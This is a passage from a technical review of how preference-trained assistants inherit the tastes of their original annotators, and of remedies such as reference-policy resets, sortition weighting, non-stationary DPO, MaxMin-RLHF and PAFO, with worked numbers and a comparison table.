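The first term pushes the two scores together. The second keeps the weights θ near their original values θ₀, so that the model doesn't give every reply the same score. For a Llama-based reward model, the average disparity fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its scores on four parts of a general benchmark also fell, by 5 to 11 points. For a Gemma-based one, the disparity fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points and the benchmark scores fell by 3 to 6. Li and colleagues call this a slight compromise, which seems to understate the loss for the Llama model. They also used results on the test data to choose which models to report, so the gains may be overstated.

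A smaller disparity is an improvement only if agreement rises for the worse-served groups. A reward model with random outputs would have no disparity, because it would agree with every group half the time. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups that had been poorly served and sometimes fell slightly for others.

Even so, equal scores would not correct a biased policy, because KL-penalised training would leave its starting odds as they were.

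### Data for the tests

The audit used PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models. Participants rated the replies and completed a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. This makes PRISM useful for comparing broad groups, but it averages only 20 people per country, too few to detect a 5-point gap under the assumptions above. Li and colleagues also caution that PRISM may over-represent English speakers and people with good internet access.

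Community Alignment, a newer dataset from Meta, is much larger. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each country. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, so a developer can measure how much people disagree when given the same choice. The company could use the Brazilian data, but would have to collect its own in Egypt and Japan.

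The choice of replies in a test matters as much as the choice of people. If neither of two replies contains an apology, contractors and new users may choose alike, and the test won't detect a bias about apologies. Zhang and colleagues found this problem in ordinary preference data. When a language model wrote four replies to an everyday prompt independently, the set included one that reflected traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When the team used a single prompt to request four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Standard alignment methods struggled to learn traditional preferences from the original replies in the PRISM dataset and did much better with the more varied ones.

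It is hard for outsiders to test a commercial model for inherited bias in this way, because they rarely know the source group. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis showing that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. Helpfully, though, the public preference dataset HelpSteer2, which originally gave only the average of five annotators' scores, now includes each annotator's score.

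### Finding groups without labels

If nobody recorded the annotators' backgrounds, the company can look for annotators who make similar choices. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models together using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which model best explains each person's choices and retraining each model on the choices of the people it explains best.

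Suppose one reward model gives the apology a 70% chance of being chosen and another gives it 30%. If someone chooses the apology in eight of ten comparisons, those choices are about 161 times as likely under the first model as under the second. Choosing it in a single comparison would give a ratio of only 2.3, so the method needs several comparisons from each person.

Kim and colleagues used a similar procedure, assigning each user to the reward model with the lowest error on that user's held-out comparisons. With four reward models, the procedure recovered their four simulated groups exactly. With two, it separated users who wanted simple replies from those who wanted expert ones, but mixed people with opposite tastes in humour. A company that looked for only two groups could therefore miss an inherited bias about humour. They also tried the method on 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries,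 but could not check the result because the annotators' true groups are unknown.

For real data, the company can check whether the same groups reappear from different random starts and whether adding another group improves predictions on held-out comparisons. It should train these reward models from the pretrained model rather than from its current reward model, which may already contain the contractors' preferences. If 80% of the contractors but only 30% of the new users fall into one group, that group's preferences reasonably approximate the source group's.

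### Old bias or changed preferences

To distinguish an inherited bias from a change in everyone's taste, such as tiring of cheerful small talk, the company can ask the same people to repeat the same comparisons after a year. If it asked new people, a different result could come from differences between the two groups.

Suppose 200 new users compare a reply that opens with small talk with one that doesn't, and 40 of them choose differently a year later. If 21 switch towards small talk and 19 away from it, the switching is probably the ordinary inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues observed. If 6 switch towards it and 34 away, tastes have changed, since chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in 100,000 tries. Repeating a few comparisons within one session would show how much switching to expect when tastes haven't changed.

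The company can then compare the final policy with both sets of answers. If the policy fits what the new users wanted a year ago but not what they want now, it is out of date. If it fits neither set, and a policy that started from the new users' preferences fits both better, the starting models are the more likely cause.

The panel should include people who have stopped using the assistant, or it will miss the people the assistant served worst. It should also include some who have never used it. If, over the year, regular users in Japan come to prefer direct refusals and non-users don't, the assistant has probably changed its users' preferences.

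## Correcting inherited group bias

A company that finds an inherited bias can change the models that training starts from, the data, the objective, or the practice of giving everyone the same assistant. Most published remedies come from research on fairness between groups, and their developers tested them in a single round of training. Their formulas are therefore the main evidence of how well they would remove a bias already in the starting models.

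### Changing the start

Even a perfect new reward model, trained from scratch on the new users' comparisons, would not remove the inherited bias if the contractors' policy remained the reference. The penalised objective adds the new reward to the reference policy's log-odds. It adds the same amount whatever the starting policy, so the odds of a direct refusal would stay 81 times as high as if the new users had shaped that policy. To cancel the reference policy's effect, the company would have to subtract β log π_ref(y) from the reward of every reply y. With β = 1, this amounts to preference matching, which sometimes produced meaningless text.

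A milder remedy is to replace the reference policy. Suppose β = 1 and 70% of new users prefer the apology. Training with the contractors' policy as the reference then produces 79% direct refusals. Using a reference that gives both replies equally often produces 30%, which matches the share of new users who prefer direct refusals.

Even a pretrained model can favour some groups, so the company may not find a neutral reference among its earlier checkpoints. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Two countries already lagged when preference training began, probably Egypt and Japan, judging by the order in which the paper lists the countries. Both had more data than India or China, and the researchers attribute the lag to the pretrained model. Returning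 to that model would remove the contractors' influence but not this older bias.

Another option is to average two reference policies, and the kind of average matters when one of them almost never gives a particular reply. Suppose the contractors' policy apologises once in a million times and a second policy, trained on the new users' own replies, apologises half the time. Averaging their probabilities gives a reference that apologises 25% of the time, while averaging their log-probabilities gives one that apologises about once in a thousand times. Either way, the company has to run both models during training.

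A new reference model changes the optimum but not the policy's weights. If the company keeps training the old policy with PPO, PPO learns from replies generated by that policy, which may never include an apology that PPO can reward. The company would need to reset both the reference and the policy, or first use SFT to train the policy to apologize.

Retraining both models on pooled data, from a checkpoint that predates the contractors, prevents them from inheriting bias through their weights and makes retention penalties unnecessary. It is also one of the few remedies with evidence from several rounds, which comes from an experiment by Wolf and colleagues, though the preferences in that experiment never changed. Retraining requires the old comparisons, and their mix can pass the contractors' preferences on to the new models. Restarting from the SFT model also keeps whatever the contractors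 taught through their example replies.

### Changing the data

Citizens' assemblies often choose their members by sortition, a lottery with quotas that make the panel resemble the population. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied sortition to the 1,394 people in PRISM who supplied usable comparisons. They set quotas to match US adults on seven attributes, including age, education and religion. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Among all lotteries over such panels, their algorithm picks the one that maximizes the smallest individual chance of selection, then the second smallest, and so on.

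One version of the method trains only on the comparisons of a single panel drawn this way. The other keeps everybody's comparisons and weights each person by their chance of selection, qᵢ:

loss = (1/k) · Σᵢ qᵢ · (average loss on person i's comparisons)

Here k is the panel size. This loss equals the average of the first version's loss over all the panels the lottery might draw.

The team trained Llama models with DPO and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions. The questions tested 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. At 8 billion parameters, the panel's model beat a model trained on all the comparisons 61.8% of the time, while the weighted model beat that same baseline only 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6–53.4%).

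If the two versions have the same loss on average, representativeness alone can't explain why one did so much better. The team drew only one panel, which may have been unusually good by chance. Every model also received the same number of updates, so training went through the panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times and the full set twice. Shorter runs gave the same ranking with slightly smaller gaps. The weighted result has fewer alternative explanations, but it is small, and part of it may come from giving each person equal influence regardless of how many comparisons they supplied.

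Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. If 800 comparisons come from contractors and 200 from new users, the company can give the groups equal influence by counting each comparison from a new user four times. An average estimated from these 1,000 comparisons is then only about as precise as one estimated from 640 equally weighted comparisons. The method also needs demographic records, which few preference datasets include. It needs quotas based on traits that affect the preferences being measured, because a panel balanced by age and gender might still include nobody who likes apologies.

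Sana and colleagues started from pretrained models because instruction-tuned ones already carry earlier alignment. The company would start from the contractors' policy, and evenly split feedback would leave the contractors' 9 to 1 odds unchanged.

Group-balanced replay has the same weakness. The company would reserve a quarter of the replay buffer each for the contractors, Brazil, Egypt and Japan, instead of filling it with the contractors' comparisons because they came first. That would stop replay from repeating one group's taste. Apparently nobody has tested this in continual alignment. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Ramesh and colleagues of two groups with different preferences, where weighting the groups by size had no effect because they were already equal in size.

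The company could also be more selective about which comparisons it collects next. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) treats the question in its title as a problem of spending a fixed budget. For a comparison that nobody has been asked about, the expected loss is:

p · (1 − p̂)² + (1 − p) · p̂²

Here p is the share of a group that would choose the first reply and p̂ is the model's prediction. If 30% of new users would choose the direct refusal and the old model predicts 70%, the loss is 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a correct prediction. The method gives each group the fewest questions needed to meet its minimum, then uses the rest of the budget where the remaining losses are largest. This would direct questions to the points where the contractors' model makes confident but wrong predictions. But the company doesn't know p in advance, so it would need to estimate it from a small pilot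 sample in each country.

### Discounting old comparisons

If the company keeps its old comparisons, it can give them less weight as they age. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, multiply the DPO loss of a comparison from time step t by:

γ^(T − t − 1)

Non-stationary DPO gives older comparisons less weight, multiplying the weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step back in time. With γ = 0.95 and 100 past steps, a comparison from the first step has 0.6% of the weight of one from the last. The method needs only a date for each comparison.

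The team simulated a gradual change from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, using survey data and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly by the final opinions, against about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped. The team also switched abruptly from one reward model's labels to another's, and non-stationary DPO's discounting gained as much as 20 points when the switch came late. When preferences didn't change, non-stationary DPO did as well as ordinary DPO.

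In the team's bound, the shortfall in reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while bounds for unchanging preferences usually shrink with the square root. This suggests that halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data, rather than the usual four times.

Discounting a comparison reduces its influence on the current run but can't undo the updates it caused in an earlier run. This is clearest in strict continual alignment, where later rounds leave out the contractors' comparisons. Those comparisons already have zero weight, yet the contractors' preference survives in the policy and the reward model.

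Suppose the company has ten equal batches of comparisons, eight from contractors followed by two from new users, and 70% of the contractors and 30% of the new users choose the direct refusal. Without discounting, the direct refusal is chosen in 62% of the pooled comparisons. Discounting with γ = 0.5 lowers its weighted share to 40%. But if the reference policy is the contractors' policy and β = 1, the optimal policy still refuses directly 86% of the time, compared with 94% without discounting.

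The experiments by Son and colleagues share this limitation. They train the reference policy on the dataset's preferred replies, without discounting the old ones, and then keep it fixed. All 100 time steps also belong to one training run, so the experiments simulate changing preferences but not successive rounds.

The age of a judgment is also an imperfect substitute for knowing which group made it. Discounting older judgments would weaken the blind contractors' objection to tables along with the taste for direct refusals, and it would not correct bias from contractors the company rehires next year.

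### The limits of a single reward

Even with unlimited data, one reward model can't fit groups that disagree. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If φ* is the set of weights that fits the pooled comparisons and φᵤ* is the set that fits group u, then:

‖φ* − φᵤ*‖ ≥ ε (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

η(u) is the group's share of the feedback, D limits the size of the features, and ε measures how much more the group's preferences differ from a comparison group's than any other group's do. The mismatch is therefore largest for a small group with unusual tastes. From this they derive a minimum for how much reward the group loses when a policy trains on the pooled model instead of the group's own.

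The result concerns a reward model that has no information about who is asking. If users in Japan write in Japanese, the language of the prompt distinguishes them from the contractors, so one model could learn both groups' preferences.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect with users simulated by GPT-4. When two groups supplied equal amounts of feedback, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group supplied ten times as much feedback as the other, the model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

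Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group and maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

maximise minᵤ E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and makes a PPO update for that group. On one pair of simulated groups, the resulting policy beat the original Tulu 2 model 57.5% of the time by the majority's preferences and 60.0% by the minority's. A policy trained on a single reward with a 10 to 1 imbalance between the groups scored 55.1% and 45.1%. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The minority's gain is plausible, but the majority's is small enough to be noise.

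This objective can sometimes remove the starting policy's influence, even though the penalty still refers to a fixed reference policy. Suppose the contractors' reward model gives the direct refusal 0.85 and the apology zero, while the new users' reward model gives the apology 0.85 and the direct refusal zero. The table compares averaging the two rewards with maximising the smaller one.

| Objective | β | Direct refusals, contractors' start | Direct refusals, new users' start |
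|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Any value | 90% | 10% |
| Worst-off group's reward | 1 | 79% | 21% |
| Worst-off group's reward | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

The average reward is the same for both replies, so optimising it leaves the starting odds unchanged. Under the max-min objective, the new users are worse off whenever more than half of replies are direct refusals, and their reward keeps lowering that share. If β is below about 0.39, this effect is strong enough to bring the policy to an even split from either starting point.

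This depends on comparing scores across groups, which Bradley-Terry data can't justify. Adding one point to every score from the contractors' reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged but makes the new users always count as worse off. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy then apologises 99.8% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that under weak conditions only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this kind of ambiguity, and recommends the plain average.

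The company could set the zero point by hand, but the choice matters. If it measures each group's reward relative to the starting policy, any move towards apologies counts as a loss for the contractors, and the max-min objective keeps the 9 to 1 odds. Measuring how far each group is from its own best reply restores the even split.

### Weighting groups by their losses

Ramesh and colleagues compare groups' losses instead of their rewards. Their method, group robust preference optimisation, minimises the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss. To do this, it keeps a weight for each group, multiplies the weight by an exponential function of the group's loss, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Groups whose losses stay high therefore gain influence over the policy.

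On the five-country data, a variant with a squared loss raised the accuracy of the worst-served group and narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst groups. The weights moved towards the two countries that had lagged at the start.

The method may still miss an inherited bias, because DPO's loss measures changes from the reference policy. At the start of training, that loss is about 0.69 for every comparison, so a group that the contractors' policy serves badly has the same loss as the contractors. The weights respond later, if that group's preferences turn out to be harder to learn. To correct an inherited bias directly, the company could base the weights on each group's win rate, which reflects what the assistant writes.

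In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) aim to help small groups without hurting large ones. They train a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons, then make a specialist for each minority by training a separate copy further on that minority's comparisons. The final model starts from one of these specialists and learns from all of them by matching the probability that the relevant specialist gives to each comparison. Training requires group labels, and using the final model requires a user's identifier and past choices.

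| Reward model, on the DSP dataset | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not personalised | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, minorities weighted more heavily | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise a gain of 43 points over the ordinary model, but personalisation alone accounts for 38 of them. The specialist model's result is the most relevant to continual alignment. This model started from one that the majority had dominated and trained only on the minority's comparisons, and its accuracy on the majority's preferences fell to about chance. In that setting, later training without a retention penalty readily overrode the earlier group's preferences in a reward model.

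PAFO corrects only the reward model, so a policy trained on it would still start from the odds set by the contractors' preferences. PAFO also counts a change as an improvement only if it leaves no group worse off than under the existing model. If that model already favours the contractors, this rule protects their advantage.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change how reinforcement learning scales rewards. Where ordinary GRPO compares a reply only with others to the same prompt, their version compares its reward with all past rewards for the user's preference cluster p:

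advantage = (R − μₚ) / σₚ

μₚ and σₚ are the running mean and standard deviation for the cluster. If a cluster's rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, eight replies that all earn 0.4 each get an advantage of 1. Ordinary GRPO would give them zero.

In a film recommendation task with about 6,000 users, the method learned faster than GRPO and reached a higher average reward on three models. Clusters of similar users worked better than random ones. But an average can hide the results for small clusters, and the method keeps the penalty for leaving the reference policy. It also can't reward a reply that the policy never writes. If every reply to the new users has always been a direct refusal with the same reward, that reward equals the cluster's mean, so the advantage is zero.

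### Costs to other groups, and noise

Helping the worst-served group can make others worse off. On the DSP data, giving minorities more weight raised their accuracy by 3 points but lowered the majority's by 2, and overall accuracy fell from 77.1% to 75.8%. The same weighting helped both groups on the other dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, so this trade-off isn't inevitable. Fair Reward Modeling, the regulariser from the audit of nine reward models, also lowered general benchmark scores. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative and offer a version that balances the worst case against the average.

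Some of the loss a remedy causes may be the intended removal of a group's inherited advantage. In the earlier example, contractors gained 9 points of satisfaction because training started from their preferences. If a remedy lowers their satisfaction by 9 points, it removes only that advantage. A larger drop, or a loss of accuracy that affects everyone, needs a separate justification.

Noise is the more difficult problem. If a group is evenly split on a comparison, no model can get its average loss below 0.69. For a group that agrees 90% of the time, the minimum is 0.33. A method that always prioritizes the group with the highest loss could keep training on the first group after its loss has reached the minimum, and neglect the second. The worst-case training of Hashimoto and colleagues has a similar weakness.

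The five-country experiment largely avoided this problem because its comparisons left out disagreement within each country. For each question, the team took a country's most popular answer as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. Real comparisons from Japan would include choices from the 30% of users who prefer direct refusals.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) defines a group's residual as the satisfaction its members would get if each received their own favourite reply, minus what they get from the best single mixture of replies that the constraints allow. The guarantee is much stronger for a group with a small residual, and it holds for all groups at once, even if they overlap. Better training can't close the gap when the residual is large. The company could likewise have several members of each group judge the same pairs, estimate the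 minimum loss that their disagreements imply, and subtract it from the group's loss. But if the constraints include staying close to the contractors' policy, even the best mixture will reflect the contractors' taste.

### Serving groups differently

If the contractors and the new users disagree about apologies, the company can use a separate reward and a separate version of the assistant for each group. Separate rewards don't cancel each other as pooled ones do, so with a suitable β, the new users' reward can bring their version to the share of apologies they want.

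Training a reward model for every group is expensive and doesn't help people outside those groups. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, instead give a transformer a few of a person's comparisons as input and have it predict that person's other choices, without further training. They prove that a simple version fails for some people even with unlimited examples. This version averages a person's choices and applies a fixed linear rule to recover the strength of the preference, but the true relationship is curved. For instance, if the rule is exact for someone who chooses apologies 70% of the time, it would predict that someone who chooses them 90% of the time does so only 84% of the time.

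Sun and colleagues conclude that binary choices are not enough to recover a person's preferences, and add response times because people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. This conclusion is broader than their proof, which covers only a single layer with linear attention. Given enough varied comparisons, ordinary logistic regression can recover a person's preferences from binary choices under the same Bradley-Terry model. Response times may still reduce the number of examples needed. But someone in Japan reading English replies may respond slowly because of the language, and the model could wrongly infer indifference.

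A better reward model for each person helps only if the policy produces the replies that the model favours. If the company samples eight replies and sends the one that the person's reward model scores highest, the chance that at least one of the eight includes an apology is 57% when the policy apologises 10% of the time, and 8% when it apologises 1% of the time.

Sometimes one shared policy is preferable, for instance on questions of fact or safety. Shirali and colleagues show that even training a single policy correctly requires information about annotators. With anonymous comparisons, DPO ranks replies by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset, and this ranking can differ from one based on average reward across types of user. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third reply among the alternatives from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. The starting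 policy can therefore also affect which reply ranks higher when it generates the alternatives that people compare, even with unlimited feedback.

Knowing which two comparisons came from the same person is enough for an approximate correction. If someone of every type judges every pair, an exact correction is possible, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. With more than three types, any exact loss of this kind provably must discard the pairs on which they disagree.

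They tested the exact version on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The team resampled each pair's labels until the types agreed, so the test didn't account for the loss of discarded data. For real feedback, they suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and relabeling the comparisons with the average. DPO on those labels would still start from the contractors' odds.

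All these methods require the company to know more about its users. Sana and colleagues warn that demographic data creates privacy risks and can be misused, and that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. A record of someone's choices can also be revealing, even without a name or nationality attached.

Group labels can also turn into stereotypes. Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt. If the company did this with countries and the assistant apologised to everyone in Japan, that style would be wrong for the 30% of users there who prefer a direct answer. Letting people state or correct their own preference would reduce that risk. People with no label or history need a default. If the default is the original assistant, they will get the contractors' style until the company learns what they prefer.

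### Preferences that are hard to reach

A group can have an accurate reward model of its own and still get a poor policy. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows this with simulated robots. Each scripted user wanted a robot to move at a particular speed, sometimes with a preferred energy use or height as well. The reward models ranked at least 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, but training from the initial policy served mainly the users who wanted slow movement. For one user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction stayed at 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the training budget rose from 0.4 million to 3.2 million steps.

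CurriPO uses policies trained for easier users as starting points for harder ones. It keeps every policy it has trained and scores each one with every user's reward model. It then picks the user whose best available policy is weakest, leaving out users for whom no policy yet reaches a minimum score. Training for that user starts from their best available policy, which also becomes the reference for the KL penalty. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

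With 100 users and noise-free feedback, average satisfaction in the simplest task was 0.51 with CurriPO and 0.35 when the team trained each user's policy from the initial policy. In a harder task for the same robot, which added a target for energy use, the averages were 0.32 and 0.23. Training took 1.6 hours with CurriPO and 22 hours with the other method.

The version most relevant to continual alignment always continued from the latest policy. With 100 users, its satisfaction in the simplest task was 0.31, and in three of the four tasks it did worse than starting afresh for each user. Most of the improvement came from choosing the starting point from all saved policies. Randomising the order of users sharply reduced satisfaction for the hardest users. Removing the KL penalty usually lowered satisfaction somewhat and made the results more variable.

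For the company, a stepping stone might be a group that likes a brief "sorry" before a refusal. A policy that almost never writes a full apology might still write a brief one often enough to learn from, and full apologies could then become more common. Kim and Choi haven't tested this with language models or real people. They also started from a random policy, so no earlier group had shaped it.

### Which remedy addresses which route

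None of these remedies corrects feedback from users whose tastes the assistant has already changed, and each fails to address at least one other route. The company would therefore have to combine several, for example by resetting the starting models, balancing the new comparisons and checking the result with people in each country. The table gives the main route that each remedy addresses. If it lists one round for a remedy, the developers did not test that remedy in continual alignment.

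| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves open | Data needed | Rounds tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint on pooled data | Starting policy and reward model, retention penalties | Mixture of old and new data | Old comparisons and checkpoint | Four, with unchanged preferences |
| Resetting or averaging the reference policy | Starting odds in the penalty | Policy's own weights, reward model | An earlier or second policy | None for groups of users |
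| Sortition weighting | Unrepresentative feedback | Starting policy | Annotators' demographics | One |
| Group-balanced replay | Replay dominated by the source group | Starting odds | Stored comparisons with group labels | None |
| Non-stationary DPO | Old comparisons in the pool | Starting weights and reference policy | Dates | One, with simulated change |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Averaging of groups, and starting odds if β is small | Arbitrary zero points, replies never sampled | Several comparisons per person | One |
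| Group robust preference optimisation | Groups whose preferences are slow to learn | Bias already in the reference policy | Group labels | One |
| PAFO | Reward model | Starting policy | Group labels, users' past choices | One |
| Personalised GRPO | Differences in reward scale between clusters | Reference policy, replies never sampled | Cluster labels | One |
| In-context reward adaptation | Reward model, including for unseen users | Starting policy | Each user's comparisons and response times | One |
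| Averaging rewards across user types | Distortion from pooling anonymous comparisons | Starting odds | Annotators' types or linked comparisons | One |
| CurriPO | Preferences that are hard to reach from the starting policy | Reward model, later feedback | A reward model for each user | Several stages, with simulated robots |
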